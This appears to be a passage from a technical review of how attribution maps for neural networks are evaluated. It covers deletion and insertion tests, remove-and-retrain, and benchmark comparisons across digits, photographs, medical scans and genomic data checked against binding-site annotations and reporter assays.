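RISE and DeepLIFT practically tie on digits, but on photographs RISE is far ahead on insertion and DeepLIFT is far ahead on deletion. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) found that sharper maps do better on deletion and coarser ones on insertion, which is consistent with RISE's results because its maps are smooth.

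Very different maps can also get nearly the same score. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on networks that plan delivery routes. Removing each method's top-ranked stop changed the network's decision at rates within 0.02 of each other, but the methods differed on which kind of feature mattered most.

### Inputs the network never saw

A more serious problem is that the network never trained on photographs with holes in them. Its output may fall because the deleted pixels held evidence it needs, or because the image no longer resembles its training data. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may also mistake an oval patch of a photograph on a plain grey canvas for a balloon, so they inserted pixels into a blurred copy of the image instead. They didn't use blurring for deletion, because a good classifier can often infer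 what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal photographs fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but a new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information was still there, but the first network could not use it. A steep deletion curve may therefore be mostly due to the damage itself rather than the loss of information.

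Removing a motif from DNA is less drastic, because the tester can replace it with other letters and the sequence will still look ordinary. Replacing it with zeros would again produce an unusual input.

### Removing pixels and training again

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is remove-and-retrain, or ROAR:

1. Make an attribution map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels, say 30 percent, with the average colour.
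3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.

They repeated the training five times for each method and each share of pixels removed, on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs. Removing the pixels chosen by the plain gradient, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy less than removing random pixels. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random selection. One squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, takes their variance.

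The retrained network is a different model, so its accuracy doesn't show that integrated gradients is worse than guessing. Suppose a bird's beak and tail each identify the species, and the original network uses only the beak. A faithful map highlights the beak. Once the beak is removed from the images, the new network learns to use the tail, its accuracy stays high, and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant feature is gone. They suggest removing pixels in several steps and looking for a sudden drop. But a drop shows that the removed pixels held information about the label that the remaining pixels lacked, which is a fact about the data as much as about the original network.

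*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the shape of the greyed-out areas. If a map picks out a bird exactly, the grey area has the bird's outline, and the network may recognise the species from it, so a perfect map could score worse than a less accurate one.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) show in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that the shape of the removed area affects the retrained network's accuracy even when no attribution is involved. They removed half of each bird photograph, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained network was 71 percent accurate with scattered pixels removed but only 28 percent accurate with a rectangle removed, because neighbouring pixels could no longer stand in for the missing ones.

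They then blurred the maps of various methods. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and 78 of 81 scores on ROAD, a later version that removes pixels differently. This may partly explain the success of the two SmoothGrad variants, which, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, tended to remove whole objects. Anyone who reports a ROAR result should include a blurred version of each map and a random block as controls.

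### Other training runs and other baselines

Another check is to train the same architecture several times from different random starts and compare the maps, as Reynolds and Pan did for height. If a motif ranks first in one network and ninth in the next, the attribution method may not be at fault, because the two networks may rely on different motifs. In that case, faithful maps must differ. Scrambling that motif in each network's input would settle whether they do rely on it differently.

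A map can also change with the baseline. A motif that stands out against shuffled sequences but not against the background letter frequencies may still matter to the network, though anyone who claims it does has to state which baseline they used.

Training many networks also raises the question of which one to interpret. The laboratory of Peter Koo at Cold Spring Harbor looked for a way to choose without an answer key. Majdandzic, Rajesh and colleagues, in *Selecting deep neural networks that yield consistent attribution-based interpretations for genomics*, start from the idea that real motifs recur across sequences while noise does not. Their simpler measure takes the positions with the top 10 percent of scores in each sequence and counts the six-letter strings there. It then compares those frequencies with the frequencies in the sequences as a whole:

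consistency = Σ p(s) × log(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) is the frequency of string s at high-scoring positions and q(s) is its frequency everywhere. The sum is near zero if the maps highlight random places, because p and q are then almost equal, and large if the maps keep highlighting the same few strings. The second measure averages each letter's scores over three neighbouring positions and checks whether the resulting patterns cluster.

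The study tested both measures on 200-base sequences with planted motifs. Of 390 networks, 327 reached an AUC of at least 0.97. The signal-to-noise ratio for each of these was the average score at the planted motifs divided by the average of the ten highest scores elsewhere. This ratio varied widely, and test accuracy did not predict it, so the network that predicts best, which is the one people usually interpret, may not have the highest ratio.

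Majdandzic and colleagues report that consistency generally followed map quality, though not perfectly. Across their published averages for 26 training recipes, the rank correlation with signal-to-noise is 0.78 for the clustering measure and 0.40 for the string measure. But half of the recipes used an exponential function instead of a ReLU in the first layer. The exponential tended to give cleaner maps, and much of the 0.78 comes from that difference. Among the 13 ReLU recipes, the correlation is about zero for the clustering measure and 0.72 for the string measure. Among the 13 exponential recipes, it is 0.45 for clustering and 0.14 for string. These are small samples of averages, so the exact values mean little, but neither measure seems dependable for choosing between similar networks.

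The two measures can also contradict each other on real data. Among 26 networks that predict open chromatin, one version of Basset had the lowest consistency by the string measure and the second highest by the clustering measure. Without ground truth, nobody can tell which measure is right. Majdandzic and colleagues also note that a network that has learned a few motifs well can score higher than one that has learned many.

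### Inserting and scrambling motifs

With DNA, a tester can ask the network about a whole motif directly. Tangermeme offers two such experiments. "Marginalisation" inserts a motif into many random backgrounds and averages the change in output:

effect of insertion = average of [F − F]

"Ablation" does the opposite, scrambling the stretch that contains the motif and recording the change. Schreiber demonstrates both on a model of open chromatin, using 100 random sequences of 2,114 bases with 28 percent each of A and T and 22 percent each of C and G. For the insertion, Schreiber puts ATGATGTCAT in the middle of each sequence. The ablation starts with those altered sequences and shuffles a 45-base window around the motif, keeping the counts of neighbouring letter pairs unchanged.

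The experiments measure different things, as the saturating and minimum networks show:

| Rule for motifs A and B | Output gained by inserting A into an empty background | Output lost by scrambling A when both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1 | 0 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 1 |

Someone who ran only one experiment would wrongly dismiss A under one of the rules. If a highlighted motif has no effect in either experiment, even when tested together with similar copies or a likely partner, the map is probably wrong about it.

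Random backgrounds can mislead too. The TBP model that scored random sequences close to the maximum leaves almost no room for an inserted motif to raise the output. It therefore helps to score the empty backgrounds first and to repeat the experiment in real sequences that lack the motif. Shuffling can also create a new motif by accident, so one shuffle of one sequence isn't enough.

### Whether the checks agree

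Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, compared 17 attribution methods on 20 metrics in a benchmark called LATEC. Eleven of the metrics are supposed to measure faithfulness. For images, Klein and colleagues used ordinary photographs, satellite pictures and retinal scans, with three networks for each. These are some of the ranks, where 1 is best and 17 is worst:

| Method | Faithfulness Correlation | Insertion | Deletion | ROAD |
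|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 1 | 10 | 8 | 17 |
| Gradient × input | 3 | 8 | 5 | 15 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| DeepLIFT | 7 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| Plain gradient | 11 | 15 | 9 | 13 |

Faithfulness Correlation compares the scores of groups of pixels with the change in the model's output when those pixels are removed. Guided backpropagation ranks first on this metric and last on ROAD, so a developer could make the method look best or worst by choosing which of the two to report.

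Insertion and deletion rank some methods differently, but across all 17 methods their ranks have a correlation of 0.81. The correlation between deletion and ROAD is −0.18, so a method's rank on one is almost no help in predicting its rank on the other. Grad-CAM's good rank on ROAD fits Song and colleagues' finding that blurry maps do well there.

Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on a method's rank more closely than random ranks would. The faithfulness metrics did in 44 percent of cases on average. They agreed best for Expected Gradients, another name for Gradient SHAP, and never better than chance for covering patches of the image. Hooker and colleagues found large gains from VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad, but Klein and colleagues found no substantial gain in faithfulness from such additions.

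They advise using many metrics and reporting how much the results differ. This protects against a lucky choice of metric, but an average rank combines measurements of different things, and several metrics may share the same flaw, such as using inputs with holes. A scientist with a particular claim can do better by testing it directly. For example, inserting and scrambling a motif tests whether a network uses it, and the attribution method's average rank on photographs hardly matters. Positive results are good evidence that the map is faithful about that motif, though they don't confirm the exact score of every letter.

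### Faithful to a network that is wrong about the cell

Two networks can use different patterns to predict the same thing. Schreiber compared BPNet and Beluga, two models that predict where the protein MYC binds. BPNet's maps highlighted almost only MYC's own motif, while Beluga's highlighted many motifs associated with open chromatin. Both sets of maps may be faithful to their networks. MYC may need those other motifs, or Beluga may have learned that MYC usually binds where chromatin is already open. More experiments on the two networks would describe this difference in greater detail but would not show which network is closer to the biology.

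In the earlier example, a network relies on protein A's motif, although only the neighbouring protein B opens chromatin in a living cell. A's motif would still pass all of these checks. Inserting it into random backgrounds raises the predicted accessibility, and scrambling it lowers the prediction. The map changes when the tester randomises the network's weights. New networks trained on the same data may well learn the same association, in which case their maps would agree. A's motif also recurs across sequences, so the consistency is high.

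## Whether image rankings carry over to photographs and medical scans

Deletion curves and the weight-scrambling test don't require known correct attributions, so they can be used on any set of images. If we run the same tests on the same attribution methods with digits and with photographs, we can compare the methods' rankings directly. This is the closest available test of whether results on digits transfer.

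### From digits to photographs

Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, ran 17 attribution methods on eight datasets, using 256 correctly classified images from each.

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST digits, FashionMNIST (clothes) | Small network with two convolutional layers |
| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house numbers) | ResNet20 |
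| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | ResNet18 |

The researchers used up to 14 metrics, including deletion and insertion, and compared each method with a map of random numbers. On MNIST, most methods beat the random map on nearly every metric. On FashionMNIST, the Grad-CAM family, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, SmoothGrad and VarGrad did clearly worse than the others. The image size and network design were the same for both datasets, so switching from digits to clothes was enough to expose differences between methods that were not visible on MNIST.

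Gevaert and colleagues made the most direct comparison of small and large images when they tested DeepLIFT against DeepSHAP, a slower method that builds on DeepLIFT to estimate Shapley values. For each metric, they counted the share of images on which each method scored better. On MNIST digits, DeepLIFT scored better on a majority of images for almost every metric. On CIFAR-10, the two were much closer. On ImageNet photographs, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80 percent of images for most metrics. Someone who chose between them using digits would have picked the wrong one for photographs, but the choice would have made little difference because their average scores were similar on all three datasets.

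The weight-scrambling test gave mixed results. Gevaert and colleagues randomised all the network's weights and failed a method if its new map had a rank correlation above 0.2 with the old one. Guided backpropagation failed on all eight datasets, while the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients passed on all eight. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image instead of single pixels, passed on MNIST, the only dataset on which its developers had run the test, but failed on other datasets.

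Some patterns did hold across datasets. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and all three collections of photographs, methods with coarse maps did well on some metrics and methods with fine maps did well on others. Results also varied less among the three collections of photographs than among the smaller datasets. A test on one collection of photographs therefore probably predicts results on another better than a test on digits does, at least when the network has the same design.

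Part of the disagreement between small and large images may come from the metrics. One metric removes 100 random sets of pixels and checks whether each set's attribution scores match the change in the model's output. A digit image has 784 pixels and a large photograph has 50,176, so 100 random sets cover the photograph far less well. When Gevaert and colleagues repeated the measurement 100 times on the same images, the results were much noisier for large photographs. Removing random segments of the image instead of random pixels reduced the noise.

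Most of the metrics also ranked the methods more consistently from image to image on MNIST and FashionMNIST than on the other datasets. One method can therefore rank clearly best on a digit benchmark even if none would on photographs.

### The same photographs with different networks

Gevaert and colleagues changed the network along with the image size, so their study cannot separate the two effects. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) changed only the network, applying 13 attribution methods to eight networks with the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One network was ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and the other seven were vision transformers or related designs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from across the image.

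Two of their measures compare each map with the object in the photograph. The first is the share of photographs in which the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box around the object. The boxes are large, so a random pixel would fall inside one 59 percent of the time. The second is the share of total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline, which would be 18 percent for a random map. The table lists the measures in that order.

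| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM gets a perfect score on the first measure, but on the second, only half of its attribution is on the object. On EfficientViT-B2, it scores slightly worse on the first measure than a randomly chosen pixel would.

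A network that relied on the background could also produce a low score, but this is unlikely to explain Grad-CAM's result on EfficientViT-B2, because VarGrad put 57 percent of its attribution on the object for the same network and photographs. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to the network's "linear" attention, which needs less computation than standard attention and spreads information evenly over the image. The activations that Grad-CAM uses varied about half as much across the image in EfficientViT-B2 as in Swin-B.

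Across pairs of networks, the method rankings by the box measure had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.17. These figures probably understate the agreement, because eight of the 11 methods that ran on ResNet-50 scored at least 0.92, so their order is close to arbitrary.

Results on the outline measure are more encouraging for some methods. Nishankar and colleagues report this measure for four methods based on gradients at the input: the plain gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad and VarGrad. VarGrad came first or tied for first among these four on all eight networks. Most of the large changes in rank came from Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++, which use activations inside the network and so depend more on its design. However, the eight networks also range from about 9 million to 88 million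 parameters, so the study cannot separate the effects of size and design.

### From photographs to medical scans

Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues extended the comparison to medicine in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*. They tested 11 methods on ImageNet and on ten datasets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images that includes CT scans, eye scans, microscope slides, skin photographs and ultrasound. They used ResNet-50, the transformer ViT-Base, and CLIP, which has a similar transformer design but learned to match images with captions.

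They ranked the methods from 1 to 11 on each of six metrics and averaged the ranks, so a lower number is better. These are some of the averages:

| Method and network | ImageNet | CT | Eye scans | Microscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 2.67 | 7.78 | 4.42 | 4.72 |
| Grad-CAM, ViT-Base | 2.17 | 4.00 | 2.67 | 3.06 |
| SmoothGrad, ResNet-50 | 4.50 | 5.78 | 2.33 | 4.17 |
| SmoothGrad, ViT-Base | 4.50 | 7.33 | 7.58 | 6.61 |
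| SmoothGrad, CLIP | 2.83 | 7.56 | 5.00 | 5.56 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM had the best average on ImageNet and the worst on CT. On ViT-Base, it was best on both. SmoothGrad came first overall on ResNet-50 but second to last on ViT-Base, ahead only of a version of integrated gradients that follows random paths.

We calculated the rank correlation between all 11 methods' ImageNet and CT results from the published averages. It is about −0.4 for ResNet-50, 0.2 for ViT-Base and −0.4 for CLIP. With only 11 methods, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.6 in either direction to stand out from chance, so we see no sign that a method's rank on photographs predicted its rank on CT scans.

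### What the average ranks hide

An average rank can stay the same even when the scores behind it change. The study's supplement gives the scores on each metric, which show how Grad-CAM ranked on ResNet-50. The three CT datasets contain slices through the body in three directions.

| Metric | ImageNet | OrganA (CT) | OrganC (CT) | OrganS (CT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 1 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
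| Deletion | 11 | 5 | 11 | 11 |
| PIC | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| AIC | 1 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Infidelity | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Sensitivity | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Average | 4.50 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 7.33 |

PIC and AIC restore the highest-scoring parts of a blurred image and track the network's confidence and accuracy. Infidelity compares the scores with the effect of added noise on the network's output, and sensitivity measures how much the attribution map changes when the image changes slightly.

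Grad-CAM's average for ImageNet is 4.50 in the supplement and 2.67 in the main table, so it fell less than the main table suggests. But it still fell from first to last on insertion in two of the three CT datasets. With the supplement's figures, the correlation between ImageNet and CT on ResNet-50 is about −0.1.

But the average rank has several weaknesses. PIC and AIC have identical values throughout the tables, so the average counts one result twice. Any map that stays the same scores well on Sensitivity, even a blank one. A method that ranks well on some metrics and badly on others averages near 6, as would a method ranked at random. Nine of the 11 methods have CT averages between 4.8 and 6.6 on ResNet-50, so their order there may be largely noise.

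The medical images and networks raise doubts too. Kowsar and colleagues enlarged the small images to 224 by 224 pixels, which blurs them, so neighbouring pixels are nearly the same and fine details that a doctor would look for may be missing. On one dataset of eye scans and one of microscope images, ResNet-50 assigned nearly every image to the same class, so its maps there explain very little about how it tells diseases apart. The results therefore show that ranks from ImageNet don't carry over to these small images, and full-size scans could give a different order again.

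The choice of baseline may also affect how integrated gradients ranks. Kowsar and colleagues used an all-zero baseline throughout. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) compared several baselines on chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and manometry (pressure measurements). Counterfactual baselines, which are versions of the patient's own data altered to change the diagnosis, gave the best maps. Integrated gradients may therefore still be useful for scans even if it ranks poorly with an all-zero baseline.

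### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

On medical scans, a tester can also ask a radiologist to outline the disease and check whether the map highlights the same place. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven attribution methods this way on ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group outlined the same X-rays to show how well experts agree with each other.

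Saporta and colleagues turned each map into an outline by keeping only the pixels above a threshold, then measured the overlap:

overlap = area inside both outlines / area inside at least one of them

They also recorded a hit if the map's highest-scoring pixel fell inside the answer key's outline. Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven methods. Averaged over the ten findings, its overlap was still 26.6 percent lower than that of the second group of radiologists, and its hit rate was 29.4 percent lower. The largest gap in overlap was for lung lesions, at 76 percent.

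Human outlines are also an imperfect standard. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped with the answer key 56 percent more than the second group did. Even for an enlarged heart, the finding the radiologists agreed on most, their average overlap was only 0.72.

Grad-CAM's overlap could be low even when the network predicted well. For support devices such as tubes and wires, the network had an AUC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's overlap was only 0.163. The map's coarseness may explain much of this. Grad-CAM's grid had 14 by 14 cells, and an X-ray is usually about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels wide. Suppose a tube 20 pixels wide runs straight down one column of cells. A map that marked exactly the cells containing the tube would have an overlap of only 20/143, or about 0.14. Grad-CAM's scores were generally lower for small findings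 and for long or irregular ones.

### Why a plausible map may be unfaithful

Agreement with an expert's outline measures plausibility, which is whether the map looks right to someone who knows the subject. A faithful map will look right only if the network uses the same evidence as the expert. So when overlap is poor, one cannot tell from the score alone whether the method, the network or both are at fault, as Saporta and colleagues point out.

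A network may also use legitimate evidence outside the outline. Suppose a patient has a pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. A large one can push the windpipe to the other side, and a doctor may use that shift as evidence, but the outline covers only the air. Let the outline cover 60 squares of a grid, and suppose the network relies equally on those 60 squares and on 40 squares around the windpipe. The overlap of a perfectly faithful map would be

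60 / (60 + 40) = 0.6

A map that marked only the air would score 1, although it leaves out 40 percent of what the network used.

Suppose the network instead ignores the windpipe and relies on a chest tube that also covers 40 squares outside the outline. A faithful map again scores 0.6. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so the network is partly detecting that someone has already made the diagnosis. The overlap is therefore the same for sound medical reasoning and for a shortcut that would fail on new patients. A tester could find out which one the network uses by editing the tube out of the X-ray and checking whether the prediction changes.

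High overlap can also mislead. Clark and colleagues note that brain lesions often stand out from surrounding tissue in MRI scans, as cancerous cells do in microscope images. A map that followed only contrast would match an expert's outline of such a lesion, whatever the network had learned. This may affect the result in *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, which reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images. The few lesions the maps missed were typically very small or low in contrast. An edge-detection filter would be a useful control here, as it was for the watermarks.

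That study and Kowsar and colleagues' benchmark seem to conflict on how well Grad-CAM works on CT, but one measured whether the maps covered tumours, while the other mostly measured how a different network's output changed when parts of small organ images were restored or removed. A claim that Grad-CAM "works on CT" therefore means little unless it specifies the network, the task and the test.

Older results are even harder to rely on for newer models. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested 11 existing methods on models that answer questions about X-rays in words, using three sets of X-rays with annotated regions. None of the methods did consistently well, and Grad-CAM and integrated gradients, two of the most common choices for ordinary image classifiers, did poorly. The study describes its scores as faithfulness, but they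 measure overlap with the annotated regions, which reflects faithfulness only where the models relied on those regions.

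## Comparing genomic maps with laboratory measurements

A tester can check whether a map highlights the protein-binding sites listed in databases, just as X-ray maps can be checked against radiologists' outlines. As with X-rays, the network may rely on something outside the marked areas. Geneticists can also change the DNA and measure what happens, an option radiologists lack.

### An audit of five transcription factors

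Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared attribution maps with annotated binding sites for five transcription factors. They included CTCF and MAX as easy cases. SP1 binds in DNA rich in G and C, and TBP binds in A- and T-rich promoters (the stretches where genes start), so a network might predict their binding from the proportions of these letters alone. GATA1, one of the two factors in the 2017 planted-motif test, has a motif of about six letters that varies from site to site.

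The positive sequences were centred on places where experiments had found the protein on the DNA. The negatives came from other parts of the genome and were matched for length and chromosome. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three foundation models (large networks that have already learned general patterns in DNA): DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3 (NTv3). They used about 289,000 sequences for training and about 11,500, all from chromosome 9, for testing. The UniBind database supplied the positions of binding sites in over 88,000 of the sequences.

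They made maps with DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, ISM, LIME and the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how a change at one position alters the model's guesses at the letters elsewhere. To score a map, they found the window of the same length as the motif with the highest total attribution:

overlap = letters shared by that window and the annotated site / length of the site

| Factor | Sequences with an annotated site | Accuracy of NTv3 | Median overlap on NTv3 |
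|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 41% | 95.0% | Above 0.5 |
| GATA1 | 35% | 94.1% | 0.2 to 0.4 for most methods |
| MAX | 26% | 88.5% | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| SP1 | 11% | 87.2% | Near 0 |
| TBP | 5% | 85.3% | Near 0 |

NTv3 recognised GATA1's sequences almost as accurately as CTCF's, so poor predictions cannot explain their difference in overlap. Part of the difference may come from the score, because a window that is three letters off covers half of a six-letter motif but 84 percent of a 19-letter motif like CTCF's. The core of MAX's motif, CACGTG, is also six letters long, so MAX was perhaps not an easy case.

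The GATA1 result suggests that success on planted motifs doesn't carry over to real DNA, but almost everything else differed between the two tests as well. DeepLIFT highlighted GATA1 motifs planted in random DNA, while on real binding data its best window usually covered less than half of the annotated site. The 2017 test on planted motifs used a small network that had learned only the planted rule, and its score added up the attribution at every good match instead of using one best window. Sequences that GATA1 binds in a cell also contain its partners' motifs, which a network may use. A controlled comparison would fine-tune NTv3 on the planted sequences and score its maps in the same way as on the real data. High overlap there would mean that something about real DNA caused the poor result, and low overlap would mean that the cause was the model or the scoring.

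### How much the methods disagreed

The average rank correlation between two methods' maps ranged from −0.02, for integrated gradients and the Categorical Jacobian, to 0.37, for ISM and LIME. The Categorical Jacobian's low correlations are unsurprising because it explains the model's predictions of letters, whereas the other four methods explain its prediction of binding. The averages include DNABERT-2's maps for MAX, although its accuracy on MAX was only 58.7 percent.

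A rank correlation over a whole sequence also gives most of its weight to positions that don't matter. Suppose two maps of a 200-base sequence rank the 20 most important positions identically and the other 180 at random. Their expected rank correlation is 0.27, although a biologist would draw the same conclusion from both.

Zhou and colleagues therefore also compared the top 20 positions, dividing the number of positions two methods shared by the number that appeared in either list. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most, with an average score of 0.494. This means they shared about two thirds of their top 20, because two lists of 20 that share 13 positions contain 27 different positions, and 13/27 is 0.48. Zhou and colleagues describe the score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions, which understates the overlap. The other pairs agreed less, so the choice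 of method still matters.

### Whether the maps or the answer key failed

The near-zero overlap for SP1 and TBP is the most alarming result, and Zhou and colleagues suggest that base composition confounds the maps. But if a network predicts SP1 binding from GC content, its map should spread the scores over many Gs and Cs. The map would then miss the binding site but still be faithful to the network, as with the earlier TBP model that hardly relied on the motif. This shortcut is likely because the negative sequences were not matched for base composition.

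Reliance on GC content isn't always a mistake either. In *Uncovering the Mechanistic Landscape of Regulatory DNA with Deep Learning*, Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues made 100,000 mutated copies of a sequence, computed a map for each, and grouped similar maps together. Some scores appeared or disappeared as mutations created or destroyed motifs, while others formed a diffuse background that hardly changed. At the promoter of the gene PPIF, this background followed GC content, which is known to affect how DNA is packaged and how strongly genes are expressed. The background was nearly identical across attribution methods, and subtracting it made the motifs stand out. Subtracting the background from the SP1 maps would show whether it hides a weaker signal at the binding site.

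The annotations used as ground truth are also incomplete. If about half of the sequences are positives, roughly nine in ten of the TBP positives have no annotated TBP site. Missing sites are common in binding data. Alexandari, Horton and colleagues (2023), in *De novo distillation of thermodynamic affinity from deep learning regulatory sequence models*, note that many transcription factors bind places without an apparent motif. A network trained on such data has to predict binding at those places from something other than the motif.

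No one has mutated each annotated site to check that it matters, either. UniBind combines binding experiments, which locate a protein only to within a few hundred bases, with motif models that pick the most likely site in that region. A motif match is weak evidence that the cell uses the site. *Sensitive, direct detection of non-coding off-target base editor unwinding and editing* reports that in one 150-base region of open chromatin in T cells, known motifs covered 110 bases, while a model's map highlighted only 27.

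The sample is also smaller than 88,000, because that figure includes the training data and the overlap scores use only positive test sequences. If annotated sites are as common in the test set as in the full dataset, the SP1 result comes from about 56 sequences and the TBP result from about 77. These samples are large enough to show a widespread failure to find the sites, but too small to rank the methods.

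A different problem is that the audit's deletion test replaced letters with N, the symbol for an unknown base, which is rare in the DNA the models learned from. For SP1 and TBP, the area under the deletion curve was near 1 for every method, meaning the predicted probability hardly fell. Zhou and colleagues conclude that no method reliably found the features behind the predictions. But even a perfect map could give the same curve if the network responds oddly to long runs of N or uses evidence spread over the whole sequence. Deleting letters in a random order, and repeating the test with shuffled letters instead of Ns, would help separate these explanations.

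The audit therefore shows that someone who reads these maps as lists of binding sites will often be wrong, at least for factors other than CTCF, but it does not show how often the attribution method causes these errors.

### Changing every letter in a reporter assay

A reporter assay puts a short piece of regulatory DNA next to a gene whose output is easy to count. Each piece has its own barcode, so one experiment can measure thousands of versions. In saturation mutagenesis, these include every possible change of a single letter:

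measured effect = log activity with letter b at position j − log activity of the original

This is the same formula as ISM, except that the output is measured in a cell instead of predicted by the model. Each ISM score is the model's prediction for one mutation, so comparing ISM scores with these measurements tests the model, not the attribution method.

Much of this testing uses data from *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution*. According to *Meta‐analysis of massively parallel reporter assays enables prediction of regulatory function*, the organisers of the CAGI5 prediction contest took 17,500 substitutions in 14 regions from this dataset and gave entrants a quarter of the results for training.

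Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, published in January 2026, takes a million bases as input and predicts thousands of kinds of measurement. Its predicted changes in open chromatin had an average correlation of 0.57 with the contest's measurements, according to *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*. ChromBPNet, a much smaller model of open chromatin in one cell type, did about as well. Combining AlphaGenome's predictions for all cell types in a regression raised the correlation to 0.63, and adding other kinds of output raised it to 0.65. But the regression's weights are fitted to measured effects, so 0.57 is the better guide for a biologist who has the model but no measurements.

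A correlation of 0.57 means that the predictions account for about a third of the variation in measured effects (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Experimental noise probably explains only a small part of the rest. Lalanne, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers*, repeated a similar experiment and found a correlation of at least 0.8 between replicates. With that much noise, a perfect model would still have a correlation of about √0.8, or 0.9, with a single replicate.

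Models have long been better at predicting the direction of an effect. In 2019, *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models* reported that ISM predicted the direction correctly for 32 of 40 variants with significant effects, compared with about 20 expected from guessing. Researchers later used attribution maps and simulated mutations from DeepSTARR, a 2022 model of enhancer activity in fruit fly cells, to work out how the letters beside a motif and the distance between motifs affect activity. Seitz and colleagues note that experiments confirmed several of these mechanisms.

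### What a reporter assay cannot see

Saturation mutagenesis, like single-base ISM, misses two motif copies when either is enough for full activity. DeepLIFT gives such copies a score, which would look like an error when compared with the measurements. Anyone who uses these data to compare DeepLIFT with ISM should therefore also measure the effect of destroying both copies.

Lalanne and colleagues found that enhancers differ greatly in how much their activity depends on single binding sites. They measured the effects of single-letter changes in 300-base regions of five mouse enhancers. In one enhancer, destroying any one of eight binding sites removed more than 75 percent of the activity. In another, no single site had such a large effect. Destroying two of that enhancer's sites together generally reduced activity no more than the two separate losses predicted, so simple redundancy between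 pairs does not explain the result. Its activity may depend on larger groups of sites.

The study also shows that a list of binding sites is an incomplete standard for judging attribution maps. Lalanne and colleagues placed the same sites, at the same positions, in 400 different background sequences. Activity varied 150-fold on average, and the background accounted for 47 percent of the variation in log activity. A map that highlighted only the sites would look clean but omit much of what controls the enhancer.

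Measured activity also depends on where the DNA sits in the reporter. One enhancer's activity was ten times higher when its active part was at the end of the fragment closer to the promoter than when it was at the far end. Lalanne and colleagues warn that this effect could be specific to the promoter they used. A model trained on the genome cannot account for this effect, so some of its apparent errors may come from the design of the assay.

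A reporter assay also removes DNA from its usual surroundings. Salomon, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Massively parallel characterization and predictive modelling of neuronal regulatory variation*, measured about 39,000 natural variants in human neurons and found significant effects for 2.6 percent. They suggest that some sequences may be active in the assay even though chromatin silences them in the genome. Because so few variants had significant effects, a correlation over all 39,000 would mostly reflect noise, so a test of maps needs sequences that are active to begin with.

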